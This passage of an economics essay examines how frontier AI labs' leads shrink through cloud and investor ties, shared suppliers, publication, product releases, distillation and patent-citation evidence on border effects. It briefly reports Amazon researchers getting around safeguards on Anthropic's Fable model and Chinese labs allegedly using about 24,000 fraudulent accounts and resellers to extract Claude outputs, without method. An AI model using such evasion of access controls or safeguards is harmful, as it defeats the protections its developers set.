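The table shows the main ties on the public record. Most of the figures for Anthropic come from its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, which *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) examine in detail. The Google minimum is the higher figure from an amended version of the filing, reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). ABI Research is the source for Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, and *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) is the source for OpenAI's contract with Google Cloud. The two investment funds appear in *Factbox-From Amazon to Google,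 the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list published by KSL.

| Partner | OpenAI | Anthropic | Another frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Investor since 2019; main cloud host | Investor, up to $5bn (Nov 2025); cloud host, at least $44.9bn to 2033 | – |
| Amazon | Investor, up to $50bn (Feb 2026); cloud host and supplier of Trainium chips | Investor, at least $13bn by Oct 2026; cloud host and supplier of Trainium chips, at least $110.0bn to 2036 | – |
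| Google | Cloud host (by Apr 2026) | Investor, about $10bn under a Mar 2026 agreement alone; cloud host and supplier of TPU chips, at least $121.3bn | Owns Google DeepMind |
| Nvidia | Investor, $30bn (Feb 2026); chips | Investor, up to $10bn (Nov 2025); chips, through cloud hosts | Chips for SpaceXAI |
| SpaceXAI | – | Cloud host, up to $120.5bn into 2029 | Is itself a frontier lab |
| ICONIQ Capital | Investor | Investor, led a $13bn round (Sept 2025) | – |
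| D1 Capital Partners | – | Investor in several rounds | Investor in SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent |

The table probably misses some ties. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which appeared by name in both the prospectus and the partner's filing. Akamai, for example, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus never mentions Akamai.

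Most of the ties that cross the old camps are too recent to explain why company leads shortened after GPT-4. Google beat GPT-5 in November 2025, the same month Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in Anthropic, and American rivals had beaten o1 and o3 just as quickly before that. Google's and Amazon's support for Anthropic is older. The whole industry's dependence on Nvidia is older too, but it predates GPT-4's release, so it can't explain the change by itself.

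### What cloud providers learn from labs

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce federal competition law, ordered five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on those documents, is the best public evidence of what such partners tell each other. However, its evidence from the companies ends in September 2024, and the staff blacked out so much that readers usually can't tell which company a finding concerns.

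The documents show labs passing a good deal of technical information to cloud providers. More than one partnership gave the provider access to some of the lab's core technology, which the staff took to include models, training methods and source code. One provider said the partners might share "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning better ways to carry out the main stage of training. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other's teams, and a company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. One provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another document mentioned the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

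Cloud providers also learned about their partners' business. One saw weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what hardware AI would need in future years. This information is less useful than a training method, but it can still help a competitor, because a leading lab's revenue growth and the number of chips it wants in two years reveal something about what the lab expects to work.

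This knowledge can shorten a lead only if it reaches another frontier lab. Google is already a frontier lab, so a conversation inside the company would be enough. But the FTC report doesn't reveal whether Google was among the providers that received training methods, or whether anyone working on Gemini saw them. Amazon would have to tell OpenAI what it learned from Anthropic, or Microsoft would have to tell Anthropic what it learned from OpenAI. There is no public evidence that either has done so, and a cloud provider caught doing it would risk contracts worth tens of billions of dollars.

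Microsoft's record suggests that access to a leading lab's work is not enough to match that lab. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said that Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Yet neither Microsoft nor Amazon has held first place on the ECI. They may not have tried very hard, since executives at one provider agreed that it made little sense to pay for frontier research twice.

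FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected to part of the report. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, Ferguson supported publishing the facts but told readers to skip the section on possible harm to competition, or to read it with great skepticism. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry. That is a fair objection to predictions about competition, but it doesn't make the internal documents less informative. Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days after the statement. That August, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

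### What keeps information from spreading

Companies that share a supplier usually have confidentiality agreements with it and are careful about what they publish. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the price of each group of chips and the revenue targets it must meet to get more of Google's money.

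Ownership gives the cloud companies less influence than one might expect from the amounts they invested. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one class of its shares belongs mainly to strategic business partners and has no vote except where the law requires one. Zinner reports that Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit. These limits restrict the investors' control more than their access to information, because an investor without a vote can still learn a lot through a supply contract.

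An exclusive partner may learn more from a lab, because the lab does everything in one place, but exclusivity also makes it harder for the benefits to reach anyone else. The FTC found that several partnerships limited what a lab could share with other cloud companies, and Microsoft built a supercomputer in 2020 that only OpenAI could use. OpenAI and Anthropic now each use several clouds, so more providers see some of each lab's work, though each provider sees a smaller part of it.

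Federal competition law generally prevents one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, was on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. The law can also forbid rivals to exchange sensitive commercial information, such as planned prices, even through a go-between. But these rules don't stop companies from collaborating on research, and they restrict talk about prices and plans more than talk about how to train a model.

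Labs also protect themselves by leaving suppliers they no longer trust. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI, which had been buying training data from Scale, moved to stop working with it. A company that prepares data for a lab can see which skills the lab is trying to teach its next model. Google and OpenAI evidently thought a shared supplier could leak something valuable, at least once a competitor owned nearly half of it.

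### What shared owners want

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that firms with stakes in each other may share more information, but can also tolerate a bigger gap between the best firm and the rest. A company with a stake in the winner has less reason to compete to keep up, so shared ownership could lengthen a lead as well as shorten it.

Ownership stakes in AI mostly go one way. Google owns part of Anthropic, but Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so only Google has a reason to mind less about losing to the other. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes such investments as hedges on the big companies' own AI research. If Google's stake were at its 14.99% limit, a dollar of Anthropic's profit would be worth about 15 cents to Google.

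Suppose a research project would cost Google $100 million and earn it $90 million. The project would also give Anthropic knowledge worth $60 million, but reduce Anthropic's profits by $20 million by making Gemini more competitive. Without a stake in Anthropic, Google would lose $10 million, so it would drop the project. With a 15% stake, Google would get back 15% of Anthropic's $40 million net gain, or $6 million, which still isn't enough. If the knowledge were worth $100 million, Google would get back $12 million and go ahead. But if the project reduced Anthropic's profits by more than the knowledge was worth, the stake would give Google another reason to drop it.

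A fuller model in López and Vives (2019), *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, gives the same result. Competing firms with owners in common do more research if a lot of knowledge spills over between them and less if little does. In a paper first circulated in 2018, Antón, Ederer and colleagues found that common ownership among American companies went with more innovation where companies could easily use each other's technology, and with less where they mainly competed for the same customers. Frontier labs do both, so these results don't clearly predict how shared ownership will affect innovation in AI.

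Studies of startups give less support to the idea that shared investors help everyone keep up. Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015), in *Exposed*, followed makers of devices for minimally invasive surgery over 22 years. Companies innovated less when one of their venture investors had also backed a competitor, probably because information leaked through the investor. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, found that venture capitalists with stakes in competing drug startups held back projects and withheld funding at the startups that were behind. An investor who did this in AI would lengthen the leading company's lead.

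Investment funds probably have little effect of this kind on the largest labs, which raise money from so many sources that no single fund could leave them short of it. Funds also know more about a lab's revenue and spending plans than about its training methods. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, securities law generally prevents it from giving important news to selected investors first. Its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November 2026, but The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* describes venture firms keeping their stakes. A fund that also owns part of OpenAI can therefore still want both companies to do well, even if Anthropic tells it less.

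A company that invests in a lab may still act against the lab's interests. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's newly released Fable model, and Amazon took its concern to the White House. Amazon did this even though Anthropic had provided more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter, and Fortune (2026) described it as the trigger for a damaging dispute between Anthropic and the federal government. Amazon may have had good reasons to raise the matter, but it was evidently willing to risk harming a company in which it had invested billions.

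Ordinary trade may do more than ownership to keep suppliers from shutting rivals out. SpaceXAI competes directly with Anthropic, yet Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That revenue gives SpaceXAI a strong reason to keep supplying a competitor. But the arrangement is less secure than Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

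Nvidia has a similar interest in supplying many labs, because a single dominant customer could demand lower prices. Smaller companies don't always benefit. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods. The FTC's staff worried that cloud companies might favor the labs they had invested in. But the largest labs have since gained suppliers that had invested in their rivals, as Amazon now supplies OpenAI and Microsoft supplies Anthropic.

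### How a supplier passes on a lesson

A supplier can use what it learned from one customer to help another without revealing any secrets. Suppose a lab trains a model on 20,000 chips that exchange results after every step, and the chips spend 15% of their time waiting for one another. The lab sends its chip supplier a timing log. The supplier's engineers find that the chips could start the next calculation while the exchange continues, so they change the software that manages the exchange, and the waiting time falls to 5%. When the supplier releases the next version, every customer who installs it gets a similar improvement.

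The other customers benefit from the report without learning who made it or what model the lab was training. The supplier learns more, because the log may show the size of the model's parts and how the lab divided the work among its chips.

In this example, chips that did useful work 85% of the time now do it 95% of the time, so training is about 12% faster. If a leading lab's effective compute (its computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power) grows tenfold a year, to take an illustrative figure, an extra 12% equals only a little over two weeks of growth. At that rate, a supplier would have to pass on several such improvements to account for even two months of a lag.

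Lessons take longer to reach hardware. A lab might tell a chip designer that its next models will need more memory or will work with less precise numbers, and the designer can plan for this in a chip that arrives a few years later. The FTC quotes Anthropic as saying in November 2024 that it was working closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future generations of Trainium. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. If Anthropic's advice improved those chips, OpenAI will benefit too.

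Something similar may have happened in the other direction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that OpenAI and Microsoft had designed the AI infrastructure of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, together "at every layer". Anthropic now rents part of Azure. Broadcom may be another link. It leases equipment to Anthropic under agreements worth $161.2 billion, and announced in October 2025 that it would help OpenAI build its own chips.

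These are the clearest possible cases of knowledge passing between American labs through a supplier, but nobody outside the companies knows how much that knowledge is worth. In the FTC documents, one company estimated that designing chips together had improved the chips' performance for the price, but the public version gives no figure. Anthropic may also have received cheaper computing in return for its advice, and Amazon may charge OpenAI more for better chips. To the extent that the companies paid for what they got, this was ordinary trade and not a spillover.

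Moving to a new supplier is also slow. OpenAI agreed to switch to Azure in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving its software there 17 months later. Programs written for Nvidia's chips don't run directly on Amazon's Trainium chips, and the FTC's staff suggested that other developers might struggle to adapt to a supercomputer built for OpenAI. Anthropic has reduced this problem by learning to use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which it manages as a single pool. Unlike a lab that uses one kind of chip, it can therefore benefit from improvements by any of the four suppliers.

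### Evidence from other industries

In *Local Intermediate Inputs and the Shared Supplier Spillovers of Foreign Direct Investment*, Kee (2015) measured this effect more directly in a simpler industry, garment manufacturing in Bangladesh, using data on which factories bought from which local suppliers. As foreign-owned factories expanded, their suppliers offered more and better materials, which Bangladeshi-owned factories using the same suppliers could also buy. This explained about a quarter of the growth in the range of products the local factories made and about a third of their productivity gains.

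However, good factories might choose good suppliers and would then have improved anyway. To address this, Kee used a change in European trade policy that affected foreign-owned factories' demand for local materials. The local factories' choices hadn't caused that change, so it gives a better idea of what the shared suppliers contributed.

Javorcik's earlier study, *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?* (2004), covers the first half of the process, in which the supplier learns from a demanding customer. It found that Lithuanian companies became more productive when more foreign firms operated in the industries they sold to. Foreign customers may have demanded better quality or taught their suppliers how to provide it.

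A garment factory's main inputs are cloth and thread, and better materials quickly improve what it can sell. An AI lab gets much of its advantage from software and research it produces itself. It may also keep an improvement to itself instead of asking a supplier to make it. A third of productivity gains is therefore probably too high an estimate for AI. A comparable study would need data on how efficiently each lab used its chips before and after a supplier's updates, which no lab publishes regularly.

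### Partners that cross borders

The suppliers in Bangladesh were local, so most of the benefit stayed in the country. Nvidia sells its chips around the world and lets anyone download its main programming tools. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips, so an improvement prompted by a San Francisco customer's complaint could help DeepSeek in Hangzhou almost as soon as it helped a lab in Palo Alto. Export controls limit which new chips Chinese labs can buy, but software improvements often work on older ones too.

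Unlike Nvidia's chips, those designed by Amazon and Google were available only through the two companies' own clouds as of the FTC's report. Lessons built into Amazon's Trainium chips reach Amazon's cloud customers, which are mostly companies in the United States and countries friendly to it. If American labs keep moving from Nvidia's chips to cloud companies' own chips, suppliers will probably carry less knowledge abroad. Chinese labs that switch to domestic chips will also lose the benefit of Nvidia's improvements.

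Investors also fund AI labs across national borders. SoftBank, a Japanese company, put $30 billion into OpenAI's February round, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund led a $30 billion round for Anthropic. Salesforce's venture arm has invested in both Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian lab. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has backed Anthropic and Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is based in Paris. None of these connections has brought Japan, Singapore, Canada or France level with the American frontier, so what investors learn is evidently not enough on its own to close the gap.

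Chinese labs are also linked by ownership. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and trains its own models, reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot AI. That is more than twice the share of Anthropic that Google can own under its present limit. Alibaba's and Moonshot's models first beat GPT-5 at the same time, which could easily be a coincidence but is also what one might expect if the labs were learning from each other. If shared ownership did help, it helped the two labs keep up with each other while both remained behind the American labs.

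## Publication, product releases and distillation

A lab can also learn from rivals without hiring their staff or sharing their suppliers. It can read what they publish, study what they release, or train its own model on their models' answers. None of this requires being near the rival, so one would expect it to help a lab in Hangzhou about as much as one in Palo Alto.

### From open papers to withheld methods

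Google published the transformer design in a 2017 paper. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and Chinese labs use it too. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, the mix of training data and the amount of compute. It left all of these out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its internal review tougher and was holding back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was to stop competitors from benefiting from the research, and work exposing weaknesses in Google's products also became harder to publish. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats a DeepMind researcher's remark that it would be unthinkable for Google to release the transformer paper today.

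Meta used to give away its models as well as its papers. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that open models were the way forward, partly because outside developers would help improve Meta's. According to Epoch AI, the company seemed to be backing away from open releases by April 2026. It had reportedly discussed abandoning an open-weight model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favor of a closed one, and it planned to offer open versions of its next generation only "eventually".

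The leading American labs still publish a good deal in 2026, but little of it would help a rival train a better model. A major release usually comes with benchmark scores and a long account of safety tests. Google and OpenAI have also released some smaller open-weight models, and DeepMind's embargo delays papers but doesn't ban them. The labs rarely disclose how they made their best current models, including the design, the data and the experiments that failed.

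Chinese labs have tended to do the opposite. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for extending the American lead, notes that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. But several Chinese labs explain their methods in detail. DeepSeek published both a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts and a low-compute form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that scores several answers to the same question against one another. Its paper on R1 even described two approaches that hadn't worked.

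*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Kimi Team at Moonshot in Beijing, describes a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them at a time. The team trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, without any of the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a run. The team attributes this to a modified version of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, had posted Muon online in 2024, and now anyone, including American labs, can use Moonshot's improved version.

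Moonshot also published a technical report on K2's successor, K3. 科技日报's *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, contrasts this openness with American models, which it describes as close to black boxes. It says new designs made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, a figure that comes from Moonshot. The report has real content, even though the commentary sounds like propaganda. *Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on the release, lists material on K3's training data, its reinforcement learning and the software Moonshot built to run it all.

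This openness may not last. Anthropic says Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models proprietary, and Epoch AI says Alibaba has done so since mid-2024. Baidu moved toward open releases after R1 came out, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

A published paper gives no head start to readers in its authors' country. Current publication practices favor American labs a little, because they can read how Moonshot's K3 works, while Moonshot has no such access to Claude Fable 5. The benefit is limited because the leader has less to learn from the follower than the other way round.

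Withholding a paper probably helps American labs more than foreign ones. If DeepMind holds a paper for six months, researchers who leave in the meantime already know roughly what is in it, and by Zeki's count most of them go to American rivals. Trade-secret law limits what they can use, but a lab in Hangzhou has to wait for publication or work out the method itself. Secrecy could therefore cause ideas to spread mostly among American labs instead of worldwide. The lag figures support this only weakly, since the average gap between open-weight and closed models was just one month longer in early 2026 than before.

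### What a product reveals

A new product shows rivals that something works, even if its maker explains nothing. Suppose a research project would cost $100 million and be worth $300 million if it succeeded. If a lab gives it a 20% chance of success, the expected return is $60 million, so the lab drops it. If a competitor then releases a product that achieves the same result, and the lab raises its estimate to 80%, the expected return becomes $240 million and the project is worth funding. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute barrier in the mile, which other runners soon broke after the first showed it was possible.

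Products also help rivals narrow their research. If a model takes a minute to answer and its maker charges for thousands of hidden words, the model is evidently working through the problem before it replies. A rival can then test that idea before other explanations for the model's high scores.

OpenAI's o1 shows how quickly this can happen. When OpenAI first showed the model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning. But it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and it published charts showing that scores rose with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, and Alibaba released one eight days later. Google released its first on December 19, and Anthropic did not release one until the following February.

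The first two of these followers were in Hangzhou. Their previews were less polished than a full release, and American labs may have had unreleased working versions. Still, these dates show little sign that the news from o1 reached China late. DeepSeek also did not need OpenAI's resources. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of its admittedly speculative figure for o1.

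The story that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within two weeks is hearsay from a footnote in Epoch AI's essay, whose author thought it didn't sound crazy. It may describe a small internal experiment, since Anthropic took another five months or so to release a reasoning model. Anthropic also may not have learned the approach from o1 itself, because John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and reinforcement learning expert, had moved there the month before OpenAI showed o1.

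AlphaFold 2 is an older case, and a clearer one because the followers were academics with few inside sources. DeepMind, in London, showed the program's results at a protein-prediction contest in late 2020. A team at the University of Washington in Seattle then tried to build something similar. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a predicted shape, and roughly what kinds of components it used. It didn't know the exact design, how DeepMind measured errors during training, or the tricks that made training work.

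The Seattle team published its program, RoseTTAFold, on July 15, 2021, the same day DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2. Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on 64 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute. Working from a rough outline, an experienced team on another continent had got most of the way to the original's accuracy in about seven months. Frontier models may not be as easy to copy. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 took nearly 3,000 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold, and a university couldn't have paid for that.

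### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. To improve a student's mathematics, for example, developers might send the teacher thousands of problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the student to produce similar ones. In the strict sense, distillation trains the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the finished text, so rivals mostly have to train on that text instead.

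Labs routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Outsiders distill them too, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This produced 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction as getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

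### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI concluded in an April 2026 essay that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but called the evidence patchy. Some of that evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models. The table shows the smaller models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
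|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond. A difference that large suggests that the student models learned some narrow skills very well, so neither figure is a reliable guide to general ability.

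Evidence that covers more subjects is thin. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers didn't rely on distillation alone. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI admits that it isn't clear how these differences in training data and model size convert into compute. Distilled models may also do worse on tasks outside popular benchmarks, especially recalling facts. Copying answers can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, so a follower still needs the chips and software to run it.

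For these reasons Epoch AI doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the illustrative rate used earlier for suppliers, distillation that cut compute needs fourfold would still save about seven months, which is as long as the average Chinese lag.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through services that resell it. Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot.

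The three cases differ greatly in size. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax got at least 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 took around four billion. The amount DeepSeek allegedly took from Claude therefore looks too small to explain much of its progress, although Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own models. MiniMax allegedly took far more than the other two, but Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were the first to match the leading American models.

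In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. He conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On September 8, three US security agencies claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

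The sharpest dispute was over Kimi K3. On July 22, six days after Moonshot announced the model, Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Fable 5 to build it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers pointed out that Kratsios had given no evidence. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

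Xian seems to have counted from when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, which first came out on June 9. Even five weeks is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so Fable 5 can't explain most of what K3 does, but it is long enough to add a rival's answers in the last stage of training. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

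Moonshot's defenders also pointed to K3's original design. This is good evidence that K3 isn't simply a copy, because a model's answers don't reveal its internal structure. But a lab can invent a new design and still train the model partly on output from another lab's model. The previous model, K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes this as a sign of such training, but K2.5 may equally have picked up the name from conversations people had posted online.

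China's government denied the accusations and defended distillation. In its July statement, the Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The ministry also said in that statement that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). In September it called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

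Sources still disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better. Anthropic thinks that action against both distillation and China's use of restricted American chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its forecast deserves some caution because the company competes with the accused labs and has long campaigned for export controls.

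### Distillation at home, and the joint response

American companies distill one another's models too. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Domestic rivals have easier access because they can buy an ordinary subscription, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones. Chinese open-weight models are even easier to distill because anyone who downloads one can see its full output probabilities. American labs can therefore use the strict version of the method on K3, while Moonshot has only Claude's text to work with.

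The labs' joint response is aimed at China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) expects antitrust law to hamper this cooperation. The White House has promised to help by sharing intelligence with the labs about foreign groups' tactics, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal.

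If these measures worked, distillation would be available mostly to domestic firms. That may be hard to do without hurting American customers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic shut off access for everyone. For a while, American rivals couldn't study the models either.

The gap equation shows why routes open to everyone don't explain a national lead. In case A, where copying is faster at home, the domestic follower closes 35% of its gap each month and the foreign one 10%. If papers, products and distillation account for five percentage points of each rate, removing them would lengthen the domestic lag only from 2.0 to 2.3 months but double the foreign lag from seven months to 14. In case B, where the American advantage is compute, both lags would double. In both cases, public routes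 shorten the American lead by more months than they shorten company leads, so they help explain why the American lead isn't longer.

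## Which knowledge stops at national borders

Labs in Hangzhou can learn from papers, products and distillation about as easily as labs in Palo Alto can. If American labs copy one another faster than Chinese labs copy them, the extra speed must come from less public channels, such as job changes and private conversations. These may depend less on being in the same country than on being in the same city, or on who knows whom. If being in the same city matters most, a lab in Boston may learn little more from San Francisco than a lab in London does. One well-connected researcher can take the knowledge to Beijing if it spreads mainly through personal ties.

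### The patent-citation method

Economists have studied this question mostly with patent citations, because patents list their inventors' home towns. Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson developed the standard method in 1993. They took a set of American patents, collected later patents that cited them, and excluded cases where a company cited itself. They counted how often the citing inventors lived in the same country, state or metropolitan area as the original inventors.

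That count proves little by itself, because industries cluster geographically. If half of all new semiconductor technology came from Korea, about half of the citations to a Korean chip patent would come from Korea even if distance made no difference. Jaffe and colleagues therefore matched each citing patent with a control, a patent from about the same date and broad technology class that didn't cite the original. At all three levels, the citing patents came from the same place as the original more often than the controls did.

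In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected that the classes were too broad. If a class for batteries covers both car batteries and hearing-aid batteries, and the hearing-aid firms are mostly in one city, their patents will cite neighbors more often than a random battery patent would, because the neighbors do the same work. Thompson and Fox-Kean chose controls from much narrower subclasses and also required them to share a subclass with the original patent. The state and metropolitan effects disappeared, but the national effect remained.

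*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) repeated both tests with far larger samples. The table shows the percentage of citing and control patents that came from the same place as the original American patent.

| Original patents | Same place | Citing patents | Broad controls | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Country | 66.4% | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| 1976 | State | 9.6% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
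| 1976 | Metropolitan area | 8.1% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 2006 | Country | 78.0% | 52.8% | 58.1% |
| 2006 | State | 18.3% | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| 2006 | Metropolitan area | 14.1% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

Under strict controls, the state and metropolitan effects for the 1976 patents fall below one percentage point, much as Thompson and Fox-Kean found. For the 2006 patents, all three effects remain. The national effect under strict controls grew from five points to 20 while the internet made foreign research far easier to read. The pattern also held among the most heavily cited patents, so an increase in trivial patents doesn't explain it.

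Kwon and colleagues, though, could find strict controls for only a third of the citing patents in the 1976 group and 43% in the 2006 group, so their test leaves out more than half of the evidence. It also counts an inventor just across a state line as no closer than one on the other coast. Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2013), in *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, measured the distance between inventors instead. Even with strict controls, citations clustered nearby in about a third of 360 technology classes. In more than a tenth, they were unusually spread out, which helps explain why an average over all classes can show no local effect.

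### Borders and distance

An apparent border effect could still reflect distance, because two American inventors usually live closer together than an American and a foreigner. Singh and Marx (2012), in *Geographic Constraints on Knowledge Spillovers*, separated the two effects using 13.7 million pairs of patents, in about four million of which one patent actually cited the other. They estimated the effects of country, state and metropolitan area on citation together, allowing for how similar the technologies were. A citation was 77% more likely within a country than across its border, 41% more likely within a state, and 77% more likely within a metropolitan area.

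Controlling for distance in miles as well shrank the border effects but didn't eliminate them. Being in the same country made a citation 1.42 times as likely for patents from the late 1970s and 1.66 times as likely for those from 2000 to 2004. Over the same period, the effect of being in the same state fell from 1.38 to 1.15.

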